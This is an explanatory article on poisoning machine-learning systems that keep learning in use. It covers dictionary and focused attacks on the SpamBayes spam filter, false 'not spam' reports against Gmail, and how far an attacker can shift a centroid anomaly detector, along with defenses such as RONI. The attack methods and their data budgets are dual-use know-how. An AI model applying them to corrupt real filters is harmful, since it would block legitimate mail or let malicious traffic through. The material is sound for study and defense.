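# How users corrupted learning systems before language models, and what carries over to neural models that learn in use

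## How a system that learns in use can be steered

Engineers train many machine-learning models once, on a fixed collection of examples, and nothing users send after release changes them. Other systems keep learning after release. Spam filters retrain on recent mail, network monitors re-estimate what normal traffic looks like, and recommender systems take in each day's ratings and clicks. Microsoft promoted its 2016 chatbot Tay as a program that would get smarter by talking to people. This is commonly called online learning, which means updating a model from new data while it is in use, either after every item or by frequent retraining.

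Anyone who can send data to a system that learns in use can influence what it learns. Doing so deliberately is called poisoning, and spammers did it to email providers well before large language models existed.

### The learning loop

SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, shows the mechanism well. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, picture an organisation that runs one copy for all its staff and retrains it every week or so. A week then goes like this:

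1. Mail arrives from colleagues, customers and strangers.
2. The current filter scores each message and marks it as spam, as ham (legitimate mail) or as unsure.
3. The messages that will serve for training get their labels. Users may correct the filter's mistakes or sort a batch by hand. In some systems the filter's own verdict simply stands.
4. The operator retrains. SpamBayes counts how many spam and how many ham messages contain each word, and turns the counts into a new score for that word.
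5. The new filter takes over and sorts the following week's mail.

In symbols, $f_{t+1} = H(D_t)$, where $D_t$ is the labelled data the operator holds after week $t$, $H$ is the training procedure and $f_{t+1}$ is next week's filter. But $D_t$ depends partly on $f_t$. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes two ways this happens. The old model may select or label some of the new training data directly. It may also influence what people notice: a user who finds spam in the inbox will probably report it, while a legitimate message in the spam folder may go unseen, so nobody corrects its label.

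Some anomaly detectors, which flag traffic that differs from what they have learned is normal, learn without human labels. Before retraining, the operator discards the traffic that last week's detector flagged and treats the rest as normal. Any harmful traffic the detector missed then helps define what the next week's detector treats as normal.

Operators put up with this because a model that isn't retrained becomes outdated. Most learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Spam campaigns change, networks grow and customers' tastes shift, so the assumption fails even when nobody is attacking. Retraining also offers some defense, since an opponent who has studied last month's filter has to start again. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalls that when statistical filters went mainstream,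 most people in the field expected them to fight spam for their users. Since then, he had instead watched a cat-and-mouse game between spammers and the filters' programmers.

An attacker can use the same flexibility. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) note that because an online learner changes its predictions over time, an adversary has an opportunity to shape the change. They add that a gradual attack may be hard to detect, which makes sense because the operator installed the system to follow gradual change.

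### Adding data is enough

An attacker can do all of this by adding new examples through ordinary use of the system, without breaking into the operator's computers or editing or deleting stored examples.

Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption and describe how it could hold for email. If the organisation retrains on all its mail, the attacker's messages are included. If somebody labels a training set by hand, the attacker's messages go in correctly labelled as spam. If the filter retrains only on its own mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter gets wrong, which is harder but may still be possible. The assumption is fairly modest, because their attacker writes the body of a message but has little control over its headers, and never gets an attack message labelled as ham.

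An attacker who adds $a$ messages to $n$ honest ones controls a share $\nu = a/(n+a)$ of the training data. Adding 101 messages to 10,000 gives a share of 1%, which was enough to make SpamBayes useless in experiments. The honest messages stay in the training data and limit how far the attacker can move a word's score, but this protection is weaker for rare words. As Huang and colleagues point out, a common word has so many honest examples that its score barely moves, while a few attack messages can greatly change the score of a rare one.

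For email, it is natural to measure an attacker's effort by counting messages. Network traffic needs a different measure because each data point is a slice of time to which everybody on the network contributes. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish an insertion model, in which the attacker adds a few examples and controls them completely, from an alteration model, in which the attacker can change many examples by a limited amount. Their traffic attacker can send extra packets through a link but cannot delay or remove anyone else's, and effort is measured by the amount of traffic added.

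### The Barreno taxonomy

The standard vocabulary for such attacks comes from the 2006 article by Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later expanded it. The vocabulary sorts attacks along three axes.

The axis of influence separates causative attacks, which change what the model learns, from exploratory attacks, which exploit a model as it stands. These are now more commonly called "poisoning" and "evasion". Suppose a spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" An evader respells or rewords it until the existing filter lets it through. A poisoner first sends harmless mail reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two lines look the same to a filter that considers only which words occur. If the filter trains on the harmless line as legitimate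 mail, it is more likely to let the advertisement through later. Barreno and colleagues note that the filter has to retrain before the campaign starts, and that words strongly typical of spam, such as "Viagra", are harder to make look legitimate this way.

The second axis is the kind of damage. An integrity attack makes the system accept what it should reject, as when the watch advertisement reaches the inbox. An availability attack makes the system reject or spoil so much legitimate input that it becomes useless. A spammer might want this because a user who keeps losing real mail will turn the filter off and then see all the spam. In 2006 the Berkeley group defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of either kind that the system is effectively unusable. Its 2010 definition emphasizes false positives, meaning legitimate items that the filter blocks. The 2006 definition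 fits systems that produce output better than the 2010 one does, because a chatbot can become useless but has no false positives in any obvious sense.

The third axis is specificity, a spectrum that runs from targeted to indiscriminate attacks. A contractor who wants a client's mail filter to block one rival's bid is mounting a targeted attack, while someone who wants the filter to block ordinary mail in general is mounting an indiscriminate one.

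Two choices on each of three axes give eight classes of attack, some more common than others. Exploratory availability attacks on learning components are rare. Barreno and colleagues give the email example of a spammer who forges the victim's address as the sender, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox. This attack hardly involves the filter. They suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service and cannot influence training has better options than attacking the learning component.

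They also restate the axes as a game, which defines the difference between evasion and poisoning precisely. The defender chooses a training procedure $H$. Training on a dataset $X$ gives a model $f = H(X)$, and the players are then scored on the model's errors on a second dataset $E$, the inputs it receives in use. In the exploratory game, the attacker influences only $E$, with more or less knowledge of $f$. In the causative game, the attacker also influences $X$, and therefore $f$. The other two axes describe whether the errors let harmful inputs through or block legitimate ones, and whether they affect a few inputs or many.

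We can therefore tell evasion from poisoning by checking how the model behaves once the attacker is gone. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, so it treats everyone else's mail as before. A poisoned model keeps making errors on messages the attacker never sent, until retraining removes them.

Bursztein (2018) describes both evasion and poisoning attacks on Gmail's spam filter in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on his anti-abuse work at Google. In the evasion attack, a spammer noticed that Gmail displayed only the last copy of a repeated attachment, and filled an invisible first copy with the names of reputable web domains to make the message look respectable to the filter. In the poisoning attacks, advanced spammer groups reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the boundary that the classifier learns.

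In a system that keeps learning, an attack can be both evasion and poisoning. An intrusion that gets past a self-labelling detector later becomes one of its training examples. Similarly, spammers often pad their messages with innocent words to get past a filter. When users report these messages, the filter trains on them as spam and starts to treat the innocent words as weak evidence of spam. This is a mild form of availability poisoning, even though the spammer only wanted to evade the filter.

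### Four questions to ask of any learning system

The taxonomy describes attacks, but it is less useful for explaining why some learning systems are easier to steer than others. That depends mostly on who can write to the model, who supplies the label, how long an input keeps its influence, and whose outputs it changes.

Anyone who knows an email address can send messages that the filter behind it learns from. Supplying data to a monitor on a backbone network requires control of a machine that can send traffic through the right link. Where users contribute through accounts, a provider can cap what each account contributes, but attackers can still buy more accounts. Bursztein considers the industry's rate limits a major reason for the black markets in accounts and IP addresses.

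An attacker who controls both an example and its label can teach a learning system almost anything. In a personal or office filter, the recipient labels the mail and has no motive to cheat. Huang and colleagues argue that such users are hard to trick into labelling spam as legitimate but easier to trick into labelling legitimate mail as spam, for instance by scrambling a legitimate message and making it look like spam. They therefore thought integrity attacks that need spam falsely labelled as legitimate were unrealistic for SpamBayes, and built availability attacks instead. They concede in a footnote that webmail is different, since many of the users who label mail may be malicious. When a detector learns from unlabelled data, its previous model in effect supplies the labels, so the attacker only needs to submit examples that the current model accepts.

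The training window is the set of past data that still influences the model, so it determines how long an input counts. A short window lets the system adapt quickly, but it also lets a recent burst of bad data dominate. If the system keeps all past data, the model becomes hard to shift, but it also follows legitimate changes more and more slowly. Discarding old data may not remove all of its influence, because the old model may have helped choose the data that replaced it. Huang and colleagues called secure retraining an open issue in 2011.

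If each user has a separate filter, a poisoner damages one mailbox at a time. In the organisation that Nelson and colleagues describe, everyone's mail trains a common filter, so a message to one employee can change how another's mail is filtered. Learned changes are shared state if they affect all users, and session state if they are confined to one user's session. Barreno and colleagues observe that an intrusion detector trained from scratch at each site has little data and cannot learn of a new intrusion before it strikes there, whereas one global set of rules adapts faster. The drawback they stress is that an attacker with access to a public copy can test an intrusion against it and know that it will work everywhere. A second drawback of shared state is that poisoning it can affect every user.

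### Attacks in the wild, experiments and proofs

The literature on poisoning mixes three sorts of evidence, and it is easy to read one as if it were another.

Reports from deployed systems show that people have tried such attacks. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider that relied on users' votes to identify spam. Spammers were using bots to run compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on their own incoming messages, so that they could keep using their sending addresses for longer. The paper's detection method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Both sources are good evidence of motive and scale but weaker evidence of effect, since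 Bursztein does not say how far any of the attempts moved the filter.

Nelson and colleagues built sample inboxes from a public collection of 92,189 emails, added attack messages and measured the errors before and after. Laboratory experiments like this can measure precisely how much damage a given share of attack messages does to a given program, but they cannot show whether anyone would bother to attack it. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that the attacks they knew of on deployed filters tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, or evasion. They chose to study poisoning because it was peculiar to learning systems and potentially more harmful.

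The two bodies of evidence also describe different attacks. The Berkeley experiments used correctly labelled spam to make a filter block good mail. The webmail spammers used false labels to get spam through. The Berkeley group had set that variant aside because it saw no plausible source of false labels, but the spammers used millions of compromised accounts to supply them.

The third sort consists of proofs about simplified learners. The oldest is from Kearns and Li, who in 1993 considered an attacker with complete control over a fraction of the training examples. As Barreno and colleagues report it, if that fraction reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, the attacker can in general prevent the learner from getting its error rate down to $\varepsilon$. For a target error rate of 5%, the threshold is a little under 4.8%. This is consistent with SpamBayes collapsing at 1%, because the theorem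 limits what even a very good learner can withstand, and an ordinary learner may fail below that limit. The theorem also assumes that the learner trains only once, so it doesn't apply to the weekly loop, in which each model helps to choose the next one's data.

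## Spam filters taught to reject legitimate mail

An attacker who controlled 1% of SpamBayes's training messages could make the filter fail because of how it uses word counts to classify mail. The method, which Nelson and colleagues describe in full, is simple enough to work through by hand, and the arithmetic shows which words' scores an attacker can change. The programmer Paul Graham proposed the original version in a 2002 essay, and Gary Robinson revised its statistics a year later.

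### From word counts to a verdict

SpamBayes splits each email, headers included, into tokens, most of which are words. For every token $w$ it counts the spam and ham messages that contain it, $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$. It also needs the total numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, $N_S$ and $N_H$. The raw score of the token is

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S \;+\; N_H(w)/N_H}$$

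If a word appears in a fraction $p$ of the spam and a fraction $q$ of the legitimate mail, the formula reduces to $p/(p+q)$. A word seen only in spam scores 1, a word seen only in legitimate mail scores 0, and a word equally common in both scores 0.5. Each message counts once, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word within one email.

A word that has turned up in a single message would get a score of 0 or 1 on very thin evidence. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a prior belief $x$, the score it assumes for a word it has never met:

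$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ sets the weight of the prior. The prior matters less as more messages contain the word.

To classify a new email $E$, the filter picks at most 150 of its tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores with Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent significance tests:

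$$I(E) = \frac{1 + H(E) - S(E)}{2}, \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\log f(w)\Big)$$

The sum runs over the $n$ chosen tokens. The function $\chi^2_{2n}$ gives the probability that a chi-square variable with $2n$ degrees of freedom falls below the value in the brackets. $S(E)$ has the same formula as $H(E)$, with $1-f(w)$ in place of each $f(w)$. When nearly all the tokens have high scores, $H(E)$ is close to 1 and $S(E)$ is close to 0, so the message score $I(E)$ is close to 1. $I(E)$ is close to 0 when nearly all the tokens have low scores, and in the middle when the evidence is mixed.

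The filter labels each message by comparing its score with two thresholds, which the user can change. By default, a message that scores up to 0.15 is ham, one above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is unsure. Some mail programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure label on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a spam label, because a filter that is unsure about everything saves its user no time.

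### What a hundred emails do to a word

Take a mailbox with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. An attacker sends 100 emails that all contain a certain word, and the user correctly marks them as spam. The effect depends on how common the word already was in legitimate mail:

| Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|---|
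| 5 | 0, then 100 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0, then 100 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 10, then 110 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

After the attack, the rarest word appears in 100 of 5,100 spam messages, or 1.96%, and in 5 of 5,000 legitimate ones, or 0.1%. Its new score is $1.96/(1.96 + 0.1)$, or about 0.95, so a word that used to be perfect evidence of legitimate mail is now strong evidence of spam. The most common word appears in 500 legitimate messages, so it still counts as evidence of legitimate mail, though weaker evidence than before.

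The attack emails make up about 2% of all spam, so any word that was absent from spam and appears in less than about 2% of legitimate mail ends up scoring above 0.5, which counts as evidence of spam. In this mailbox, that means any such word found in 98 or fewer legitimate messages. Most words in anyone's mail appear in less than 2% of messages.

The smoothing step restrains scores with little evidence behind them, but it doesn't help here because the attack emails count as evidence too. With $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, values chosen here for illustration, the rarest word's smoothed score rises from 0.08 to 0.95. The attack raises $N(w)$ from 5 to 105, so the prior loses nearly all its weight.

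The attack also raises the scores of whole messages. Suppose a colleague's email contains ten tokens that count towards its score, five like the rarest word in the table and five like the most common. Before the attack, the email scores almost 0. Afterwards, even though the user has labelled every message correctly, it scores about 0.77, which the filter classifies as unsure. If seven of the ten tokens are like the rarest word, the score is about 0.97 and the email goes to the spam folder.

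### Sending the whole dictionary

An attacker who wants the filter to reject all of a victim's legitimate mail has to decide which words to send. Nelson and colleagues argue that the best attack email contains every word the victim's correspondents might use. Adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the scores of the other words, and a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises, so adding words never hurts the attacker.

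Nobody can send every possible word, but the Berkeley group simulated doing so to set an upper limit. It then tried two approximations that a real attacker could send. The first was the 98,568-word dictionary of the GNU aspell spelling checker, and the second was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, the old network of discussion groups. The two lists share about 61,000 words.

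The experiments used a mailbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. The group split it into ten parts, trained the filter on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. With 101 attack emails in the training data, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The aspell dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings people use in real emails. The simulated attack with every word soon made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) also varied the mailbox's size and proportion of spam, and found that neither made much difference.

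The Berkeley group qualifies the 1% figure, which is the attacker's share of messages. Each attack message contains about as many words as a novel. At 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack adds 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original mailbox contains, and the aspell attack adds 7 times as many. Measured in tokens, the attacker supplies close to seven eighths of the training data. The filter counts messages, so its formula uses the smaller share, but anyone who looked at message sizes would spot the attack at once.

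A poisoner who sends the whole dictionary also doesn't need to know which words mark a particular recipient's email as legitimate. In 2002 Graham had reassured people about statistical filters by arguing that spammers couldn't dilute their messages effectively, because these words differ from one recipient to the next and include friends' names and work terms that a spammer can't find out. This is a good argument against evasion, where words typical of legitimate mail have to outweigh words typical of spam in the same message, but a dictionary attack doesn't depend on picking the right words. Names and specialist jargon may still escape the attack, since many of them are in no dictionary, and they are some of the best evidence a personal filter has.

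### Blocking a single message

The same argument about adding words applies to an attacker who wants to block one particular email. An attacker who knows exactly what that email will contain needs to put only its words in the spam, and can leave out the other 90,000. The Berkeley group calls this a focused attack. A contractor who wants a rival's bid filtered out could fill a few hundred spam messages with the names of competing companies, their products and their employees. Bids often follow a common template, which makes their wording easier to guess.

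The idea dates back to at least June 2004, when Boing Boing (2004) passed on a suggestion by the computer scientist Ed Felten. He had noticed that spammers in effect train their victims' filters. A big spammer could add one chosen word to the random text in his messages, and when users marked the messages as spam, filters everywhere would give that word a bad score.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 legitimate emails chosen at random, against a mailbox of 5,000 messages. They modelled partial knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets, to spam or to unsure. (They describe the 300 emails as 16% of the training set. That cannot be right for a mailbox of 5,000, so the count is the safer figure.)

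An attacker can raise an email's spam score even if he misses most of its words. The attack greatly raises the spam scores of the words he guesses correctly, which outweighs a small drop in the scores of the words he misses. Those scores drop because the total number of spam messages has grown while the number containing those words has not.

The number of emails this takes is less certain. In the published paper, 100 attack emails changed the filter's classification of 32% of the targets when the attacker guessed half the words. Barreno's thesis, a month later, reports nearly 100% for the same number of emails, mailbox size and proportion of known words. These figures are too far apart for either to serve as a precise estimate, but in both versions the success rate rises steeply with the attacker's knowledge of the target.

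In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz (2017) attacked the email invitations that the online voting system Helios sends to voters, a more worrying target than a business bid. Voters need the credentials in the invitation to vote, and an attacker has very little to guess because every invitation follows the same template. In a controlled experiment with BogoFilter, another statistical filter, poisoning easily suppressed the genuine invitations. The usual attack on a voting server is easy to detect, but here each voter just fails to receive an email and may put that down to someone's forgetfulness.

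The attack's success against BogoFilter is unsurprising. According to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a textbook chapter on the SpamBayes work, SpamBayes uses the same underlying algorithm as Thunderbird's spam filter, the learning component of SpamAssassin, and BogoFilter. The filters differ mainly in how they split mail into tokens. How much the attack would harm each one depends on what else the filter uses to make its decision. SpamAssassin, for example, treats the learned score as one of several components.

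### Testing each email before training on it

Nelson and colleagues also tried out two defenses. Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, is a held-out check, meaning a test of a proposed update on trusted data before the operator accepts it. It examines one email at a time:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the mail the filter already has.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the candidate email.
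3. Run both filters on the 50 validation messages and compare their errors.
4. Repeat this with five separate draws and average the results. If the candidate does too much harm, leave it out of the training data.

Training on so few messages makes the harm visible. One email among 21 has a weight that it would never have among 10,001.

The group tested seven variants of the dictionary attack and 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the validation set. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between these two numbers caught all the attack emails and rejected nothing else.

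The result is clear, but the test was small and the group calls its experiments preliminary. The gap is also not enormous. An attacker who knew the cut-off could presumably send more emails with shorter word lists, so that each did less harm, though the group did not test this. The check also relies on the mail the filter already has being clean.

RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. It measures errors on mail that has already arrived, while a focused attack makes the filter reject one email that hasn't arrived yet. RONI could detect the harm only if its validation set contained an email very similar to the rival's bid.

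The other defense accepts the poisoned emails and adjusts the thresholds instead. A dictionary attack raises the scores of nearly all mail, spam included. If legitimate messages still score lower than spam after the attack, new thresholds could separate them again, since shifting all the scores together leaves their order unchanged. The operator trains a filter on half of the data, scores the other half with it, and for each possible threshold $t$ computes

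$$g(t) = \frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t) + N_{H,>}(t)}$$

where $N_{S,<}(t)$ is the number of spam messages that score below $t$ and $N_{H,>}(t)$ is the number of legitimate messages that score above it. These are the two kinds of mistake a single cut-off at $t$ would make, and $g$ is the proportion of them that consists of missed spam. It grows as $t$ rises. The operator puts the lower threshold where $g$ is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95, or uses 0.10 and 0.90 for a narrower band of unsure mail.

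In the experiments, the filter with the new thresholds never marked a legitimate message as spam and marked only a moderate number as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the mailbox. The user then has to sort through the spam by hand, which is a fairly good outcome for a spammer who launched the attack to get advertisements read.

### What filter developers made of it

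Justin Mason, a developer of SpamAssassin, told the SpamBayes mailing list about the paper in April 2008. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, wrote that the attack was very similar to one in a 2004 technical report from Dalhousie University, and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. He wondered how big the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from any one message. He also thought it might be worth implementing RONI. A week later, list member Van Gasse (2008) replied in the same thread that he believed he was already doing something like RONI, "just intuitively", on the few occasions when he trained a filter by hand.

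*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) summarises a Dalhousie University report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd. When they added common English words to spam, precision (the percentage of messages marked as spam that really are spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

His suggested token limit would work well against the dictionary attack. If the filter learned from at most 1,000 tokens per message, sending the 90,000-word Usenet list once would take 90 emails. Sending it 101 times would take 9,090, so the attacker would have to supply nearly half of the training messages rather than 1%. The limit would not help against a focused attack, because the words of one target fit into one email.

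His observation that spammers weren't doing this is also good evidence that dictionary attacks weren't happening, because they would have filled inboxes with novel-length lists of words. It is weaker evidence against focused attacks, which would look like ordinary spam to everyone except the victim, who would never see the legitimate message that the filter blocked.

Before 2008, the debate over poisoning was confused, partly because people also used the word for evasion. Graham-Cumming, who wrote the filter POPFile, noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter claimed that poisoning worked, while people who had built Bayesian filters claimed that it didn't. His review of the experiments found that adding random words to spam was useless, but that carefully chosen words could work in some cases. Attacks became very effective when the spammer could learn which messages had got through,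 for example from a hidden image that loads when the recipient opens the email. Blocking such images removes this feedback.

He then tried a poisoning attack of his own, which aimed to get spam through the filter, the opposite of the Berkeley attacks. He sent the filter spam messages that each contained a single nonsense word of eight random letters. Each message raised the total amount of spam without raising the count of any real spam word, so the probability of every real spam word went down. The filter retrained on everything, using its own verdicts as labels. After 341,700 of these messages, the share of real spam it caught had dropped from 99.8% to about 97%, with 101 of 3,417 spam messages getting through. The attacker had to supply about 97% of the mail to achieve this, and the attack also improved the filter's handling of legitimate mail.

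When all of an attacker's mail is correctly labelled as spam, making a filter reject legitimate mail is much easier than making it accept spam. The dictionary attack spoiled a third of legitimate mail with 1% of the messages, because a dictionary email raises the spam score of every word it contains. A nonsense email can only dilute the scores of words in other spam. In the SpamBayes formula, it has no effect on the raw score of a word that never occurs in legitimate mail, which stays at 1 however much spam arrives. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or defeatable. That still seems right for attacks that use correctly labelled messages to get spam delivered.

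The Berkeley group's *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added a third attack, which gets spam into the victim's inbox. The group had already noted in its 2008 paper that attack emails labeled as ham (legitimate mail) could enable more powerful attacks of this kind, but getting them labeled that way was difficult.

### False reports against Gmail

On a large webmail service, attackers can label mail themselves by opening or stealing accounts and clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Google uses these clicks. Gmail keeps statistics on how much spam and legitimate mail comes from each source, such as an internet address or a domain, based on both automatic verdicts and users' clicks. It turns these statistics into a reputation score and sends mail from sources with very low scores straight to the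 spam folder. The clicks also supply training data for the rules that Google's learning system infers.

The three engineers complain that they get few clicks from honest users. Many users rarely or never report spam, and many hardly ever open their spam folder, so they don't find the legitimate mail in it. If the operator treats unreported mail as legitimate, and fewer than half of the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, most copies enter the training data with the wrong label. Google used various heuristics to avoid this.

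An attacker has more influence over a filter when few honest users submit the kind of report he is faking. Gmail handles so much mail that no spammer could supply 1% of it at reasonable cost, but the effect of a false "not spam" report depends on the attacker's share of such reports, and probably on his share of the reports about his own messages. Hardly any honest user will mark an advertisement for counterfeit watches as "not spam", so a spammer with a few thousand accounts could easily submit nearly all the "not spam" reports about it. The only opposing reports would then be honest users' "Report Spam" clicks.

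This is the setting for the 2017 and 2018 campaigns against Gmail that Bursztein reports. He calls the technique model skewing and writes that Google sees it regularly. Ramachandran and colleagues had found the same practice at a large webmail provider years earlier, and they explain why the methods then used to detect fraudulent accounts missed it. Their own method, which groups accounts by their votes, was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods built to find bots that send spam. A bot that only votes presumably gives those earlier methods little data to use.

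The sources don't settle why spammers took up false reports but not the dictionary attack, though the incentives look very different. A spammer who ruins a filter with dictionary emails helps every other spammer, and has to repeat the work for each organisation that trains its own filter. False reports benefit the spammer's own messages, and on a service like Gmail one successful campaign reaches all users at once. The accounts used to file the reports cost money, but a market for them already existed.

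Google's defenses, as Bursztein describes them, limit how much any attacker can contribute to the training data and then check the resulting classifier. No small group of users or internet addresses should account for a large fraction of the data, so the operator caps the number of examples per user or gives each further report from the same user less weight. Before a new classifier goes live, engineers run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and compare the results. The new classifier must also correctly classify a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal content that represents what the system handles. This last check resembles RONI, but it tests a whole update instead of a single email and takes far less computation. Like RONI, it can miss an attack on a sender or topic that the collection doesn't include.

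Gmail also combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep neural network and some techniques that Bursztein does not disclose, so an attacker who shifts one of them does not necessarily change the final classification.

Attackers have also used reports to get legitimate material rejected, which is the goal the Berkeley group had in mind. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization. In 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores to lower its ranking. He also shows a post from a black-market forum about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. The contractor who wants to block a rival's bid was a hypothetical example in 2008, but the motive has proved common enough. Real attackers who share it have mostly found it easier to file complaints than to calculate word scores.

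Bursztein advises never letting reports trigger a penalty directly, and instead checking that they are authentic and combining them with other signals. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from an abuse is behind it. Google has seen many cases in which attackers bought fake approval for somebody else's legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or in the hope that Google would punish the innocent owner.

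## How far an attacker can move a detector that keeps adapting

Some anomaly detectors label their own training data. An attacker can keep sending such a detector data that is slightly unusual but still accepted, until it accepts something it would have flagged at the start. For one simple detector, researchers have worked out how far an attacker can move it and how much data that takes.

The centroid detector treats every item as a point in space. A web request, for example, becomes a list of how often each short sequence of bytes occurs in it. The detector averages the points in its training data to get a centre $c$, and flags any new point that lies further than a fixed radius $r$ from the centre. If it accepts a point, it adds the point to its data and recalculates the centre. Several intrusion detection systems have used this method, partly because it needs little computation. *Security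 Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) reports that it can check over 3 gigabits of traffic per second on suitable hardware.

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph, of the Berkeley group, published the first analysis of poisoning against this detector in 2006. The problem arose from the group's work on catching email viruses. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes a system that checked outgoing mail for unusual messages and passed the suspicious ones to a second classifier.

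### The attacker's best move

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular point $A$ that lies outside the boundary. $A$ might be an exploit, an input that makes a vulnerable program run harmful code. Like the spammers, he can only add data. Kloft and Laskov also assume that he always knows where the centre is. This assumption favours the attacker, but it isn't absurd, because anyone who can watch the traffic to the protected server sees roughly the data the detector learns from.

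The detector learns only from points it accepts, so the attacker has to submit points inside the boundary. Each accepted point pulls the centre towards itself in proportion to its distance from the centre. The attacker therefore does best with a point as far out in the direction of $A$ as the detector will accept. If $a$ is the unit vector from the centre towards $A$, this is the point $c + ra$, or in practice one just inside it. The centre moves slightly towards $A$, the boundary moves with it, and the attacker puts the next point at the new boundary.

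We can measure his progress by the displacement $D$, the distance the centre has moved towards $A$ in units of the radius:

$$D_i = \frac{(c_i - c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

Here $c_0$ is the original centre and $c_i$ is the centre after $i$ attack points. A target that starts four radii from the centre requires $D = 3$, because the detector accepts the target once the centre is within one radius of it.

### A detector that forgets nothing

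Suppose the detector starts with $n$ honest points, keeps everything it accepts, and then receives only attack points. The $k$-th attack point enters an average over $n+k$ points, so it moves the centre by $r/(n+k)$. Adding up these steps gives

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives this short proof as an alternative to Nelson and Joseph's. Solving for $i$ shows that the attacker needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ points. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 3$, that is 19,086 points, and the exact sum requires about ten more. Moving the detector one more radius multiplies the total amount of data by about 2.7. The number of points grows this fast because the attacker's earlier points stay in the average, so each new point moves it less.

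This calculation assumes that the detector updates after every point, which helps the attacker. If the detector retrains in batches instead, every attack point in a batch must fall within the boundary set by the previous retraining. Each batch then moves the centre by less than one radius, however many points it contains, so reaching $D = 3$ takes at least four rounds. With $n = 1{,}000$, an attacker needs 255,000 points to do it in four rounds, but only about 21,000 over 52 weekly rounds. Boiling-frog attacks on network traffic also need less data when they are spread over more rounds.

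### A detector with a fixed window

To keep up with honest changes, many detectors store only a fixed number of points, $n$, and discard an old one whenever they accept a new one. The easiest rule to analyse is average-out, in which the detector removes one point's worth of the current average:

$$c_{i+1} = c_i + \frac{1}{n}(x_{i+1} - c_i)$$

An attack point at the boundary now moves the centre by $r/n$ every time, no matter how many came before it. The displacement is simply $D_i = i/n$, and $D = 3$ takes 3,000 points. The gap between the two detectors depends heavily on how far the attacker has to go:

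| Displacement needed | Attack points if nothing is forgotten (at least) | Attack points with a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 |

Discarding a random point has the same effect on average. Discarding the oldest point, as an ordinary sliding window does, also gives the attacker roughly linear progress, and Kloft and Laskov treat it as similar to average-out. The sliding window is somewhat weaker, though, because with $n = 1{,}000$ the first thousand attack points replace honest points from around the original centre, and each replacement shifts the average by more than $r/n$. The recursion then gives about 1,700 points for $D = 3$.

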